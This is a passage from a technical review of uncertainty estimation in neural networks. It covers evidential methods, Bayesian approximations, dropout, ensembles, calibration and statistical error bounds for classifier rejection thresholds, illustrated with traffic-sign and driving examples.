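Evidential methods therefore add a penalty, weighted by λ, for moving away from the uniform distribution. Bengs and colleagues object that λ then controls the reported uncertainty. They simulated coin tosses and computed the distribution that minimises the loss, measuring its entropy on a scale from 0 (a single point) to 9.97 (uniform). With no penalty, the entropy was 0 at every sample size. It was 8.19 both with a weight of 1 and 100 tosses and with a weight of 10 and 1,000 tosses, so raising the weight tenfold had the same effect as discarding nine tenths of the data. However, the entropy did fall as tosses accumulated, as one would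 expect if the penalty counted once for the whole data set, whereas the loss they criticise applies it to every training example.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what happens when it does apply to every example. They also corrected the earlier paper. Two of its three theorems had faulty proofs, which treated the entropy of a single point as 0 when it is minus infinity, and one of the two no longer holds. Their own result is stronger. For a wide class of evidential methods with the usual uniform prior, training with unlimited data drives the parameters towards

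α_k = 1 + p(k | x) / λ

where p(k | x) is the true probability of category k. The size of the training set doesn't appear. For a fair coin, λ = 0.1 gives (6, 6) and an epistemic value of 0.040, while λ = 0.01 gives (51, 51) and 0.005. The eightfold difference comes entirely from a setting that the engineer chose. The aleatoric value moves as well, from 0.653 to 0.688, although the coin's real entropy is 0.693 throughout.

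The formula assumes that training finds the best possible solution, so Shen and colleagues also trained real networks on growing amounts of data. Test accuracy rose, but the epistemic value stayed almost constant. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) likewise concludes that such values are relative rather than absolute. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin, 2022) had already called the regression version of the method a heuristic.

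Shen and colleagues argue that evidential networks did well at spotting unfamiliar images because they work much like the energy score. Training raises S on familiar data, and −ln S serves as the energy. A supervisor can use −ln S to flag unfamiliar inputs, but not to measure how much the network has yet to learn.

Later work on evidential networks has mostly accepted the criticism or tried to repair the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results, accepts it and uses evidential training as a heuristic, with an entropy term and early stopping to prevent collapse to a single point. Tang, Jia and Du (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, argue that the conventional penalty lets the parameters grow too large, and they derive a loss that keeps them smaller. That alone would not resolve Shen and colleagues'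 criticism that S fails to respond to the amount of data.

To address this, Shen and colleagues train many networks on random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The epistemic value then falls with more data, and the finished network still needs only one pass, but training takes as much computation as it does for an ensemble.

In Hofman and colleagues' benchmark, the two evidential methods were consistently worse than the plain network at rejecting errors and among the worst at recognising unfamiliar images. Hüllermeier co-wrote both this benchmark and the 2022 critique, so the benchmark isn't an entirely independent test.

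### The VOLTA study of auxiliary losses

Learned variances and evidential networks both change the training loss. A related approach keeps the usual classification loss and adds terms meant to organise the network's activations better, in the hope that this will also make its scores better calibrated. Ray and Srivastava tested four such terms and concluded that they are unnecessary.

The VOLTA classifier starts from a frozen network pretrained on 1.28 million photographs. A small trainable encoder turns that network's output into a vector of length one, and each category has its own vector, called a prototype. The logits are the similarities between the image's vector and the prototypes, divided by a learned number called the temperature. The auxiliary losses are a margin loss, which widens the lead of the best-matching prototype; a reconstruction loss, which trains a decoder to rebuild the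 prototypes; a diversity loss, which keeps prototypes apart; and a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same category together.

Ray and Srivastava removed one component at a time, retrained on the ten-category photographs with three random seeds, and compared each version with the full model:

| Version | Accuracy | ECE | p-value of the ECE difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.2% | 0.0244 | |
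| No margin loss | 86.1% | 0.0225 | 0.48 |
| No reconstruction loss | 86.3% | 0.0235 | 0.72 |
| No diversity loss | 86.3% | 0.0232 | 0.63 |
| No contrastive loss | 86.4% | 0.0238 | above 0.69 |
| Shallower encoder | 84.6% | 0.0324 | 0.051 |
| No temperature at all | 85.9% | 0.0385 | 0.079 |
| No adaptive temperature | 86.4% | 0.0072 | 0.011 |

Removing any one auxiliary loss changed the ECE by at most 0.002. The only clear difference was that the full model was worse calibrated than the version without adaptive temperature. This is odd because temperature scaling (dividing all logits by one fitted number) is meant to improve calibration.

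Three seeds can reveal a large effect but cannot rule out a small one. The four losses might also substitute for one another, in which case removing one at a time would show no effect. It is also unclear what the "full model" was, because one part of the paper says it contains all four losses and another says it is the simplified version, which has none of them. If it was the simplified version, there would be no losses to remove. The simplified version has an ECE of 0.010 in the main comparison, well below the 0.0244 of the full model in the table.

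In the main comparison, VOLTA's 0.010 is better than the results for Monte Carlo dropout (0.0185) and temperature scaling (0.0268), but those baselines were trained from scratch on 40,000 small images, without the pre-trained network, so VOLTA's advantage may come from the pre-trained features. These features also leave less for the auxiliary losses to improve, so the losses could help a network trained from scratch even though they did not help VOLTA. The results support only the conclusion that, on one small-image data set with pre-trained features, dropping any one of these four losses made no detectable difference.

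The ablation also didn't measure how well each version ranks its own errors, which matters most to a supervisor. An appendix claims to prove that every misclassified image gets an uncertainty above a fixed minimum, so that some threshold would stop all errors, but the proof contains a sign error. If the wrong category's similarity exceeds the true one's by Δ, the correct lower bound is 1/(1 + exp(Δ/0.1)), where 0.1 is the temperature VOLTA uses for its uncertainty score. For Δ = 1 the bound is 0.00005, so VOLTA could still misclassify an image with almost complete confidence.

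## Estimates from repeated passes and ensembles

An estimate from a single pass cannot show how much an output depends on chance differences in training. If engineers train the sign-reading network twice on the same images, but from different random starting weights, the two networks may give the same output for every familiar sign but different outputs for an unfamiliar one. Several methods therefore compute the output under many settings of the weights and treat the spread of the outputs as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Each setting needs its own pass, so these methods require more computation than a softmax score.

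### A distribution over weights

A *Bayesian neural network* has a probability for every possible setting θ of its weights, instead of one fixed setting. The engineer chooses a *prior* p(θ) before training. The training data D then turn the prior into a *posterior* by Bayes' rule:

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / ∫ p(D | θ′) p(θ′) dθ′

Here p(D | θ) is the probability that a network with weights θ assigns to the correct labels. The prediction for a new input x is an average over the posterior:

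p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, θ) p(θ | D) dθ

Suppose two groups of weight settings explain the training images equally well, but networks from one group read a new sign design as "50" and networks from the other read it as "80". If each group has half of the posterior probability, averaging the networks' predictions gives each reading a probability of 50%. Ordinary training would have produced a single network from one of the groups, which might have given its own reading a score of 99%.

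The numerator in Bayes' rule is easy to compute for any one setting of the weights, but the denominator is an integral over all settings, and nobody has a formula for it when the network has several layers. Trying every setting is also infeasible, since even a toy network with 100 weights, each limited to ten values, has 10^100 settings, and image networks have millions of weights. The prior is hard to choose as well. As Weiss and Tonella note, individual weights have little practical meaning, so an engineer has few grounds for preferring one prior to another.

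In practice, engineers replace the integral with an average over a limited number of weight settings. The methods differ mainly in how they obtain those settings.

### Approximations around one trained network

*Variational* methods replace the posterior with a simpler distribution q, usually an independent bell curve for each weight. Training adjusts q to maximise

average over q of ln p(D | θ) − KL(q ‖ p(θ))

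The average rewards settings that fit the data. The KL term, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, penalises q for moving away from the prior. Each weight now has a mean and a standard deviation, which doubles the number of values to learn. A single bell curve per weight cannot represent two separate groups of good settings, so q tends to settle on one group and miss the disagreement between "50" and "80". Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues also ran out of memory on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, when they tried to train a Bayesian version of ResNet-50, a common image network (*Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, 2024).

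The *Laplace approximation* starts from a network that engineers have already trained in the ordinary way. It places a bell curve around the final weights θ*, with a width that depends on how sharply the loss rises nearby:

p(θ | D) ≈ Normal(θ*, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, including the prior's contribution. If moving one weight by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, that weight gets a standard deviation of 0.1 (ignoring its interactions with other weights). A weight that must move by 1 to raise the loss by the same amount gets a standard deviation of 1, because the data constrain it less.

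The matrix H has one entry for every pair of weights. A robot-control network with 550 million weights would need about 3 × 10^17 entries, so users keep only part of the matrix. In its comparison, *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) applies Laplace to only the last layer of image classifiers. For a large photo collection, it also ignores all interactions between weights to save resources.

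*Monte Carlo dropout* needs even less extra work. Dropout is a training technique that randomly sets each neuron's output to zero with some probability, so that the network does not depend on any single neuron. Engineers normally switch it off after training. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed leaving it on, running the same input through the network many times and measuring the spread of the outputs. They proved that a network with dropout before every layer of weights is equivalent to an approximation of a Bayesian model called the deep Gaussian process.

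The engineer's choice of p strongly affects the spread. Take a single input x with weight w, and rescale the output by 1/(1 − p), as is usual, to keep its average at wx. Its variance is then

(wx)² · p / (1 − p)

With p = 0.2 the standard deviation is half the size of the output, and with p = 0.5 it is as large as the output. The variance does not depend directly on the number of training examples, so more data can change it only by changing w. The spread can also nearly vanish in a large network. Henne, Schwaiger and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Deep Learning With Safety-Related Metrics*, found almost no variation between passes of VGG16, a large image network, on any of three image sets. They suspect that the network had learned so many redundant paths that dropping some made no difference.

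The dropout rate seems to matter less for ranking outputs. Weiss and Tonella trained ten networks at each of nine dropout rates on three tasks. Average precision was much the same at rates up to 0.7 on handwritten digits, but on colour photographs it began to decline at a rate of about 0.4. One likely reason the rate matters less is that a higher rate widens the spread for all images, which need not change their ranking.

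### Deep ensembles

Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several complete networks instead. Each network starts from different random weights and trains on the whole training set in a different random order. For classification, the ensemble's prediction is the average of the networks' softmax scores. They tried ensembles of 5 to 15 networks. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) reports that, in those experiments, five networks already gave a large improvement over one, and going beyond ten added little.

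For regression, each member has a mean μ_m and a learned variance σ_m², and the variance of the combined prediction is

average of σ_m² + variance of the μ_m

If three networks estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead as 38, 40 and 42 m, each with a standard deviation of 1 m, the combined estimate is 40 m with a variance of 1 + 2.67 = 3.67, or a standard deviation of 1.9 m. *Autonomous Driving With Perception Uncertainties* (2024) uses an ensemble of six networks to estimate distances for its cruise controller. To make the networks more varied, each has a different architecture and was trained on a different random 80% of the data.

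The ensemble recipe contains no prior and no posterior, and whether it counts as Bayesian depends on interpretation. *A Comparison of Uncertainty Estimation Approaches in Deep Learning Components* (2020) treats the members as samples from different peaks of the posterior. This would explain why ensembles often do better than Laplace or variational methods, which usually describe the area around one peak. In the example with the new sign design, five separately trained networks have a fair chance of producing both readings between them.

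### Splitting the entropy

With several predictions for the same input, one can separate doubt within the members from disagreement between them. If p_m is the prediction of member m, p̄ the average prediction and H the entropy, then

H(p̄) = average of H(p_m) + I

Evidential networks use the same split, with a Dirichlet distribution in place of the ensemble members. They treat the average entropy as the aleatoric part of the total uncertainty and the mutual information I as the epistemic part.

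If two ensembles both assign an average probability of 50% to "30" and 50% to "80", each has a total entropy of 1 bit.

| Ensemble | Members' predictions | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All give 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| B | Half give 100% for "30", half give 100% for "80" | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The usual interpretation is that ensemble A's sign is blurred, so a closer look would help, whereas ensemble B's sign is clear but unfamiliar, so training on similar signs would help.

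### Does the split separate the two kinds?

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a small example in which the standard measure of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with the standard definition. All training inputs are of type 0, and their labels are fair coin tosses. Inputs of type 1 all have the same label, fixed by one hidden coin toss that has no effect on type 0. The system must predict the label for type 1. The true mutual information between the hidden toss and that label is 1 bit, so by the standard measure all of the uncertainty is epistemic. The standard definition of epistemic uncertainty is the part that more training data would remove. Here, a million more examples of type 0 would remove none of it, while a single labelled example of type 1 would remove all of it. Young concludes that the measure and the definition cannot both be right, and that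 whether data can reduce an uncertainty depends on where the data come from.

The paper's result on ensembles is more serious for a supervisor. If every member has learned the correct prediction for type 1, which is 50–50, they all agree, and the ensemble's measured disagreement is 0 bits when the true value is 1 bit. Ensemble A's result in the table could therefore come from a clear sign of a kind that none of its members had encountered. Young proves that disagreement collapses in this way for networks trained to output the right average prediction for whole families of data sets.

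When a model has more weights than its training data can fix, disagreement has a different defect. In a linear model, training leaves some combinations of weights at their random starting values, and the variance between members is

α² · ‖P x‖²

where α is the scale of the starting weights and P x is the part of the input x that the training data never exercised. The variance does grow with unfamiliarity, but doubling α quadruples it with no change in the data. Neither result describes an ordinary image ensemble exactly. They do show that the number of bits depends on how the engineers trained the members, so it has no fixed meaning as an amount of missing knowledge.

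Large ensembles also complicate estimates based on disagreement. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) averages the predictions within each of several groups of models, then measures how much the averages disagree. As the groups grow, their averages become alike and their disagreement falls towards zero. If a very large network works internally like an average over many smaller ones, several such networks may agree for the same reason.

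Test results are mixed. Wang and colleagues used five-member ensembles to distinguish familiar images from images from other sources. Total entropy was the better detector on four of five pairs of image collections. For a network trained on ten categories of photographs and shown house numbers, its AUROC was 0.95, against 0.90 for mutual information. On the fifth pair, where the unfamiliar photographs had been chosen to fool such networks, total entropy did no better than guessing (0.50), while mutual information reached 0.66. Measuring only the members' disagreement, as mutual information does, can therefore discard useful information or isolate it, and an engineer has to test which happens with the images at hand.

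### Weiss and Tonella's comparison

Weiss and Tonella tested repeated-pass methods as supervisors. The tasks were to classify the traffic signs, handwritten digits, colour photographs in ten categories, and photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories. They compared a single plain network with Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of 50 members and Flipout, a variational method that adds random changes to the weights at each pass. On ImageNet they could test only the plain network and dropout, because they used eight ready-made networks. They also ran every test on artificially corrupted images.

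Each method's threshold was set to reject about 1%, 5% or 10% of correct outputs on clean validation data. The table below gives results for the 10% setting, with each cell showing the accuracy on accepted images and then the acceptance rate. All methods in the table use the highest softmax score, averaged over passes or ensemble members where there are several.

| Task | Plain network | Dropout | Ensemble | Flipout |
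|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ten categories | 89%, 83% | 89%, 83% | 94%, 83% | 77%, 81% |
| Traffic signs | 96%, 74% | 98%, 69% | 99%, 68% | 97%, 68% |
| Corrupted digits | 96%, 49% | 96%, 49% | 96%, 46% | 93%, 51% |
| ImageNet | 84%, 79% | 85%, 78% | not tested | not tested |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 75%, 54% | 76%, 52% | not tested | not tested |

On corrupted digits, most supervisors raised accuracy from about 76% to above 95% by rejecting around half of the images. An ensemble of fifty networks did no better than a single network on these images. On the ten-category photographs, the ensemble was clearly ahead, but much of its lead came from more accurate predictions, since it was right on 86% of the images before any supervision, compared with 82% for the plain network. On corrupted ImageNet, a quarter of the accepted outputs were still wrong.

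On the traffic signs, the ensemble cut the residual hazard from about 3% of all images to under 1%, but raised the availability cost from about 8% to 14%. Measuring disagreement by the *variation ratio*, the share of members whose top category differs from the ensemble's, avoided this trade-off. With this measure, the ensemble accepted 77% of the images and was right on 97% of those, slightly better than the plain network in both respects.

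No method was best on every task and at every threshold. Weiss and Tonella ranked the 15 combinations of method and uncertainty measure by S-score over the three tasks that all methods could attempt. The ensemble with the variation ratio had the best average rank, 2.8. With the other three measures, including mutual information, the ensemble averaged between 6.1 and 7.6, no better than the plain network (6.2 to 6.7) or dropout (6.1 to 7.3). The ensemble's overall lead therefore depends on the variation ratio, and may be partly a side effect of accepting more outputs with that measure. On clean digits, the ensemble accepted 95% of images with the variation ratio and 88% with the other measures, probably because all 50 members agreed so often that no variation-ratio threshold could reject one correct output in ten. Accepting more images raises the S-score, which weights acceptance as heavily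 as accuracy.

Flipout performed worst, with average ranks above 12. On traffic signs, its training sometimes made no progress, and making only a few layers probabilistic solved the problem. Weiss and Tonella warn against replacing the layers of an existing design with probabilistic ones without changing anything else, but they do not conclude that variational networks are bad in general.

About 20 passes or members were enough for most measures. The variation ratio needs more, because with 20 members it can take only about 20 values, which makes it hard to set a threshold precisely. They recommend an ensemble if the computing budget allows, and otherwise dropout or plain softmax.

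### When the members agree on a wrong answer

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) reports the common conclusion that ensembles are the best practical method for models too large for sampling or variational training. Henne and colleagues reached a similar result using safety metrics equivalent to residual hazard and the share of outputs that are both correct and accepted. Ensembles gave the best trade-off overall on images of digits, ten-category photographs and German traffic signs. Five to seven members were enough, whereas dropout needed at least 10 to 20 passes. Plain softmax did surprisingly well on the traffic signs.

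Chavare (2026) found the opposite for calibration in a study of simulated car crashes, *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*. Chavare trained networks to replace a 15-minute simulation of a steel bumper beam hitting a barrier. The inputs were the thicknesses of two steel parts, and the output was the beam's movement over 101 time steps. Chavare compared a ten-member ensemble with one dropout network, which learned its dropout rates in training and made 50 passes per test. Each method gave a band of two standard deviations on either side of its mean, which should contain the true value about 95% of the time.

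| | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Average error | 2.89% | 4.50% |
| Time steps with the true value inside the band | 42% | 100% |
| Training runs | 10 | 1 |

The ensemble gave better predictions but far worse uncertainty bands. In two of the five test runs, nine of the ten members gave nearly identical predictions that were all off in the same direction, so the band was only 2 to 4 mm wide and missed the true value about 95% of the time. In the other three runs, the tenth member, which had trained badly, widened the band enough to contain the true value about two thirds of the time.

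The study is very narrow, with one author, two design variables, five test runs and bands checked at a single point on the beam. The 101 time steps within a run are not independent, so the coverage figures are effectively based on five curves. The ensemble's band included only the spread between members and omitted the original method's learned variance, which might have widened it. The dropout bands had 100% coverage against a target of 95%, which suggests that they were, if anything, too wide. Their width gives little indication of which run to distrust, since the run with the narrowest band had above-average error. Dropout was better calibrated than the ensemble, but five runs are too few to compare the two methods on discrimination.

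The mechanism is more general than the study. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, write it as an identity. Let L̄ be the average loss of the members, L_ens the loss of their combined prediction and E the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. Then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E)

The left side is a typical member's error due to lack of knowledge. The difference L̄ − L_ens comes from disagreement, which the ensemble can detect. L_ens − E is the error that remains after averaging, including any mistake that all members share, and comparing the members cannot reveal it. In the entropy split, a shared error either adds to the average entropy and is counted as aleatoric uncertainty, or does not show up at all.

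### Cheaper ensembles

An ensemble of M networks needs M times the memory and computation of one network, which is a lot for a car's computer. In *You can have your ensemble and run it too*, Meding, Bodin and colleagues (2023) avoid the extra computation by running only one member on each video frame. A car films a sign many times as it approaches, so they switch to the next member with each new frame and average the results. All members must still stay in memory.

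They tested this on 30,000 sequences of 11 frames, each covering about two thirds of a second. All methods average over the frames:

| Method | Passes per frame | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 1 | 97.34% | 2.9% |
| Five members, one per frame | 1 | 97.60% | 2.25% |
| Five members, all on every frame | 5 | 97.64% | 2.25% |
| Dropout network | 1 | 97.10% | 4.0% |

Spreading the ensemble over time lost almost no accuracy. But one network with a single frame was already right 94.85% of the time, and most of the improvement on that figure comes from the extra frames, with only about a quarter of a percentage point from the ensemble. The single-frame scores were also much better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.2%, because Meding and colleagues had corrected the scores on single frames, and averaging over a sequence then made them too low. The scheme also makes the entropy split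 harder to interpret. Each frame goes to only one member, so a difference between two outputs may come from the members or from the frames.

*Distillation* also saves memory, by training one network to reproduce the ensemble's outputs. If the network learns only the average, it loses the disagreement, since ensembles A and B would both train it to output 50–50. The evidential network that Shen and colleagues trained on the spread of many networks' predictions keeps the disagreement, but this still requires training the many networks first.

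Another approach extracts more information from a small ensemble. Wang and colleagues replace the members' average prediction with an interval for each category, from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives. In their example, three weather forecasts give rain a probability of 20%, 10% and 70%, so its interval is 10–70%. Sun gets 60%, 20% and 10%, for an interval of 10–60%, and cloud gets 20%, 70% and 20%, for an interval of 20–70%. All probability distributions that fit within these intervals form a *credal set*, and the epistemic uncertainty is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. Here it is 0.43 bits, compared with 0.35 bits of mutual information.

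To produce a single prediction, the method moves the same fraction of the way up every interval, choosing the fraction so that the probabilities add up to one. In the example the fraction is 0.375, which gives 32.5% for rain, 28.75% for sun and 38.75% for cloud. In the test with house numbers, the credal measure raised the AUROC of the epistemic estimate from 0.90 to 0.94, though ordinary total entropy already had an AUROC of 0.95. The method needs no additional networks, but it must solve two optimisation problems for each image. With hundreds of categories, Wang and colleagues merge the unlikely ones to keep the computation manageable.

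### Ensembles and Laplace on large models

These methods need the most computation on the largest networks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares a two-member ensemble with a Laplace approximation on the robot controller with 550 million weights. The Laplace approximation covered only the last layer and ignored all interactions between weights, but it still took about five hours per trained network on a high-end graphics card, longer than training another ensemble member. The ensemble's uncertainty also tracked the robot's failures much better. Because the simplifications removed most of the full method, this result is evidence only against versions of Laplace that are practical for large networks.

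To save resources, methods for language models often share one large network and vary only a small part of it. LoRA, a fine-tuning technique, freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. An ensemble can consist of several sets of these matrices, each added to the same network. *Evidential Transformation Network* likewise limits its Laplace approximation for language models to the LoRA layers.

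Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured how much disagreement this sacrifices. They trained small language models in pairs that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. If b is the shared amount of training and T the total, the share of the disagreement lost, compared with fully independent models, was about

0.857 · (b / T)^0.445

Models that separate halfway through training lose 63% of their disagreement, and the extrapolated loss for models that share 90% of their training is 82%. Pairs that differed only in their LoRA adapters disagreed a quarter to half as much as pairs that branched from the same point and continued training all their weights. A training penalty that pushed members apart increased disagreement, but mostly by making the individual members worse.

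They also compared 72 pairs of public language models of many sizes. Making the models ten times as large reduced the disagreement by roughly 24 to 37%, depending on the model family, and reduced the error that the ensemble could not detect by 42 to 53%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement reveals a larger share of their error. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of how predictable text is in principle.

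Most of the ensembles predicted text worse than a single larger model with the same total number of weights, although the gap narrowed with size and sometimes reversed on specialised material such as chess games. But among the larger public models, disagreement between ensemble members was better at identifying where a model's predictions differed from those of a much stronger model than a single model's entropy or a probe on its activations. These results are for predicting the next word or word fragment, which is quite different from judging whether a whole answer is wrong.

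## Turning a score into a probability or a bound

An uncertainty score can rank outputs well and still be far from the real error rate, whether it comes from the network's softmax layer, an ensemble or an external estimator. To correct this, engineers run the system on labelled images held out from training and record each score and whether the output was wrong. From this record they can fit a function that converts future scores into probabilities, or calculate an upper bound on the error rate.

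The images must not have been used in training, because a large network may classify nearly all of its training images correctly, which would make even a score of 99.9% look justified. The correction needs only the network's outputs and whether each classification was correct, so it also works when the network's internals are inaccessible.

### Temperature, Platt and isotonic calibration

*Temperature scaling* divides all logits by one number T before the softmax:

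p_j = exp(z_j / T) / Σ_k exp(z_k / T)

Engineers choose the T that makes the correct labels of the held-out images as probable as possible. For the sign with logits of 8, 5 and 2, a temperature of 2 lowers the top score from 95.0% to 78.6%. A temperature below 1 raises the top score, which helps if the network is underconfident. The largest logit stays the largest, so the network's answer does not change.

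*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* introduced the method for this purpose. On one network that classifies photographs into 100 categories, the method cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. Matrix scaling, which lets every logit influence every other, raised the ECE to 25.5%. It had about 10,000 parameters to fit on only 5,000 held-out images.

*Platt scaling* needs just one number s per image, so it can convert the output of any estimator, including a distance between activations:

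q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a·s + b)))

Here q is the probability of an error, and engineers fit a and b to held-out outcomes. With a = 0.5 and b = −4, a distance of 2 gives an error probability of 4.7%, and a distance of 10 gives 73%.

Platt scaling assumes an S-shaped curve. *Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher uncertainty score never means a lower chance of error. Among all functions g that never decrease, it picks the one with the smallest squared error Σ (y_i − g(s_i))². To find it, one sorts the images by score, writes down the outcomes (1 for an error), and averages neighbouring values wherever a value is higher than the next one. For eight images this might give:

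| Image, from lowest to highest score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fitted probability | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Isotonic regression can correct any distortion that preserves order, but *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) notes that it is more prone to overfitting. In the example, it assigns the lowest scores an error probability of zero based on only two images.

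*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of recalibration methods in nearly 2,000 experiments, mostly on tabular data and some on images. It judged each method by how much it improved the Brier score. Methods that fit smooth curves beat methods that sort scores into bins, although the binning methods scored well on ECE. For two-class problems, such as whether an output is wrong, the best three methods were all related to Platt scaling. Recalibration consistently helped image classifiers, but for older models on tabular data no method reliably improved on the original scores. Berta and colleagues had developed three of the leading methods (one of the best three for two-class problems and the best two for problems with more categories). Their two-class image tests included only 13 experiments.

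### When recalibration changes the ranking

Applying a strictly increasing function g to a single confidence score does not change how the images are ranked, so a threshold of t on the old score rejects the same images as a threshold of g(t) on the new one. Platt scaling with a positive slope a is such a function, so it does not change AUROC or the risk-coverage curve.

Isotonic regression never reverses the order of two images, but it can give them the same value, as with images 3 to 5 above. Many such ties reduce discrimination. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) found that histogram binning, which replaces every score in a range with one value, lowered the AUROC. Isotonic regression had the best AUROC of the methods compared, so a moderate number of ties need not do much harm.

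Temperature scaling is different, because it acts on all the logits and not on one confidence value. If d_j is the top logit's lead over category j, the top score is

1 / (1 + Σ_j exp(−d_j / T))

where the sum runs over the other categories. With two categories there is only one lead, and the score rises with it at any temperature, so the ranking cannot change. With three or more, the temperature alters how much each lead counts. Rabanser and Papernot give an example with two images:

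| | Leads over the other two categories | Top score at T = 1 | Top score at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 1 and 1 | 57.6% | 41.1% |
| Second image | 0.1 and 3 | 51.2% | 42.8% |

At T = 1 a supervisor would accept the first image before the second, and at T = 3 the second before the first.

Such a swap occurs if the two scores cross anywhere between a temperature of 1 and the fitted temperature, unless they cross again. Rabanser and Papernot expect swaps to be very rare because the scores are equal only at isolated temperatures, but that doesn't follow. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) shows with a four-category example that rescaling the logits visibly changes the risk-coverage curve, and warns that this makes comparisons between softmax-based scores unreliable. Still, temperature scaling barely changed the gap to a perfect ranking in the tests described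 earlier, so engineers shouldn't count on it to improve a supervisor.

### An upper bound from a test without errors

A calibrated probability is an estimate from a limited number of images. A safety argument usually needs an upper bound on the error rate, such as "the error rate is below 1%, with 99.9% confidence". The standard choice is the *Clopper-Pearson bound*, which is easiest to derive for a test with no errors.

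If the true error rate is p and the test images are independent, the chance of getting all n of them right is (1 − p)^n. The upper bound b is the error rate at which this chance equals a small number δ:

(1 − b)^n = δ, so b = 1 − δ^(1/n)

If the true rate were above b, an error-free test would have a probability below δ. So whatever the true rate is, the chance that a test comes out error-free and leads to a false claim is less than δ. This chance is calculated over all tests, including those with errors. Among error-free tests alone, false claims can be more common, and if a network's true rate is above b, every error-free test of it leads to one. With 99.9% confidence, δ is 0.001, and 200 error-free images give b = 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or about 3.4%. The true rate may be much lower, but 200 images are too few to establish that with 99.9% confidence.

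Solving for n gives the number of error-free images needed for a given claim, n = ln δ / ln(1 − b):

| Claimed limit on the error rate | Error-free images needed at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|
| 3.4% | 200 |
| 0.72% | 956 |
| 0.1% | 6,905 |
| 0.01% | about 69,000 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | about 6.9 million |

For small limits, n is close to 6.9/b, so a limit ten times stricter takes ten times as many images. A car that met a new sign every ten seconds would have to drive nonstop for more than two years without a mistake to support the claim in the last row. Lowering the confidence to 95% helps only a little, since it still requires about 3/b images.

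A single error makes the claim more expensive. The general bound for k errors among n images is the b that solves

Σ_{j=0}^{k} C(n, j) · b^j · (1 − b)^(n−j) = δ

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j images out of n. With one error, the 0.72% claim takes about 1,280 images instead of 956. For the supervisor that accepted 850 readings, of which 20 were wrong, the observed error rate is 2.35% and the bound is about 4.4%.

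*CORE-RL* (2026) uses the bound to certify control software and stresses that the trials must be independent and come from the same distribution. Eleven video frames of one road sign are not eleven independent trials. The engineer must also finalize the system before the test. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that choosing the operating point afterwards can make the result too optimistic. Splitting the data also increases the amount needed. Uncertainty wrappers, for example, put such a bound on every branch of their decision tree, so every branch needs its own sample.

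*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes importance sampling, a way to reduce the number of tests. Testers oversample conditions in which failures are more likely, then give those results less weight. The weights are correct only if the testers know how often each condition occurs in operation, which is easier to arrange in a simulator than on a road.

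### Choosing a threshold with a guaranteed error rate

Engineers routinely choose a supervisor's threshold, and so its operating point, after looking at the data. If they try a hundred thresholds on the same images and keep the one with the best bound, that bound no longer holds with the stated confidence.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, solve this by fixing the number of attempts in advance. The user supplies a trained network, a confidence score of any kind, m labelled images, a target error rate and δ. The procedure then works as follows:

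1. Sort the images by confidence and set the threshold at the middle one.
2. Count the errors among the accepted images and compute the Clopper-Pearson bound, using δ/k instead of δ, where k is log₂ m rounded up.
3. If the bound is below the target, lower the confidence threshold to accept more images. Otherwise raise it. Halve the remaining range each time and stop after k attempts.

Each of the k bounds fails with probability at most δ/k, so the probability that any fails is at most δ. With 5,000 images, k is 13. The final bound can exceed the target if the score ranks errors badly, so the user has to check it.

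On photographs in ten categories, their network was right about 93.5% of the time. With a target error rate of 1%, the supervisor accepted 79% of the test images, and the network was wrong on 0.92% of those. On ImageNet, they counted an answer as correct if the true category was among the network's five best guesses. With a target of 2%, the supervisor accepted 59% of the test images, and the network was wrong on 1.9% of those. They used the highest softmax score throughout because it was as good as Monte Carlo dropout on the smaller image sets and clearly better on ImageNet.

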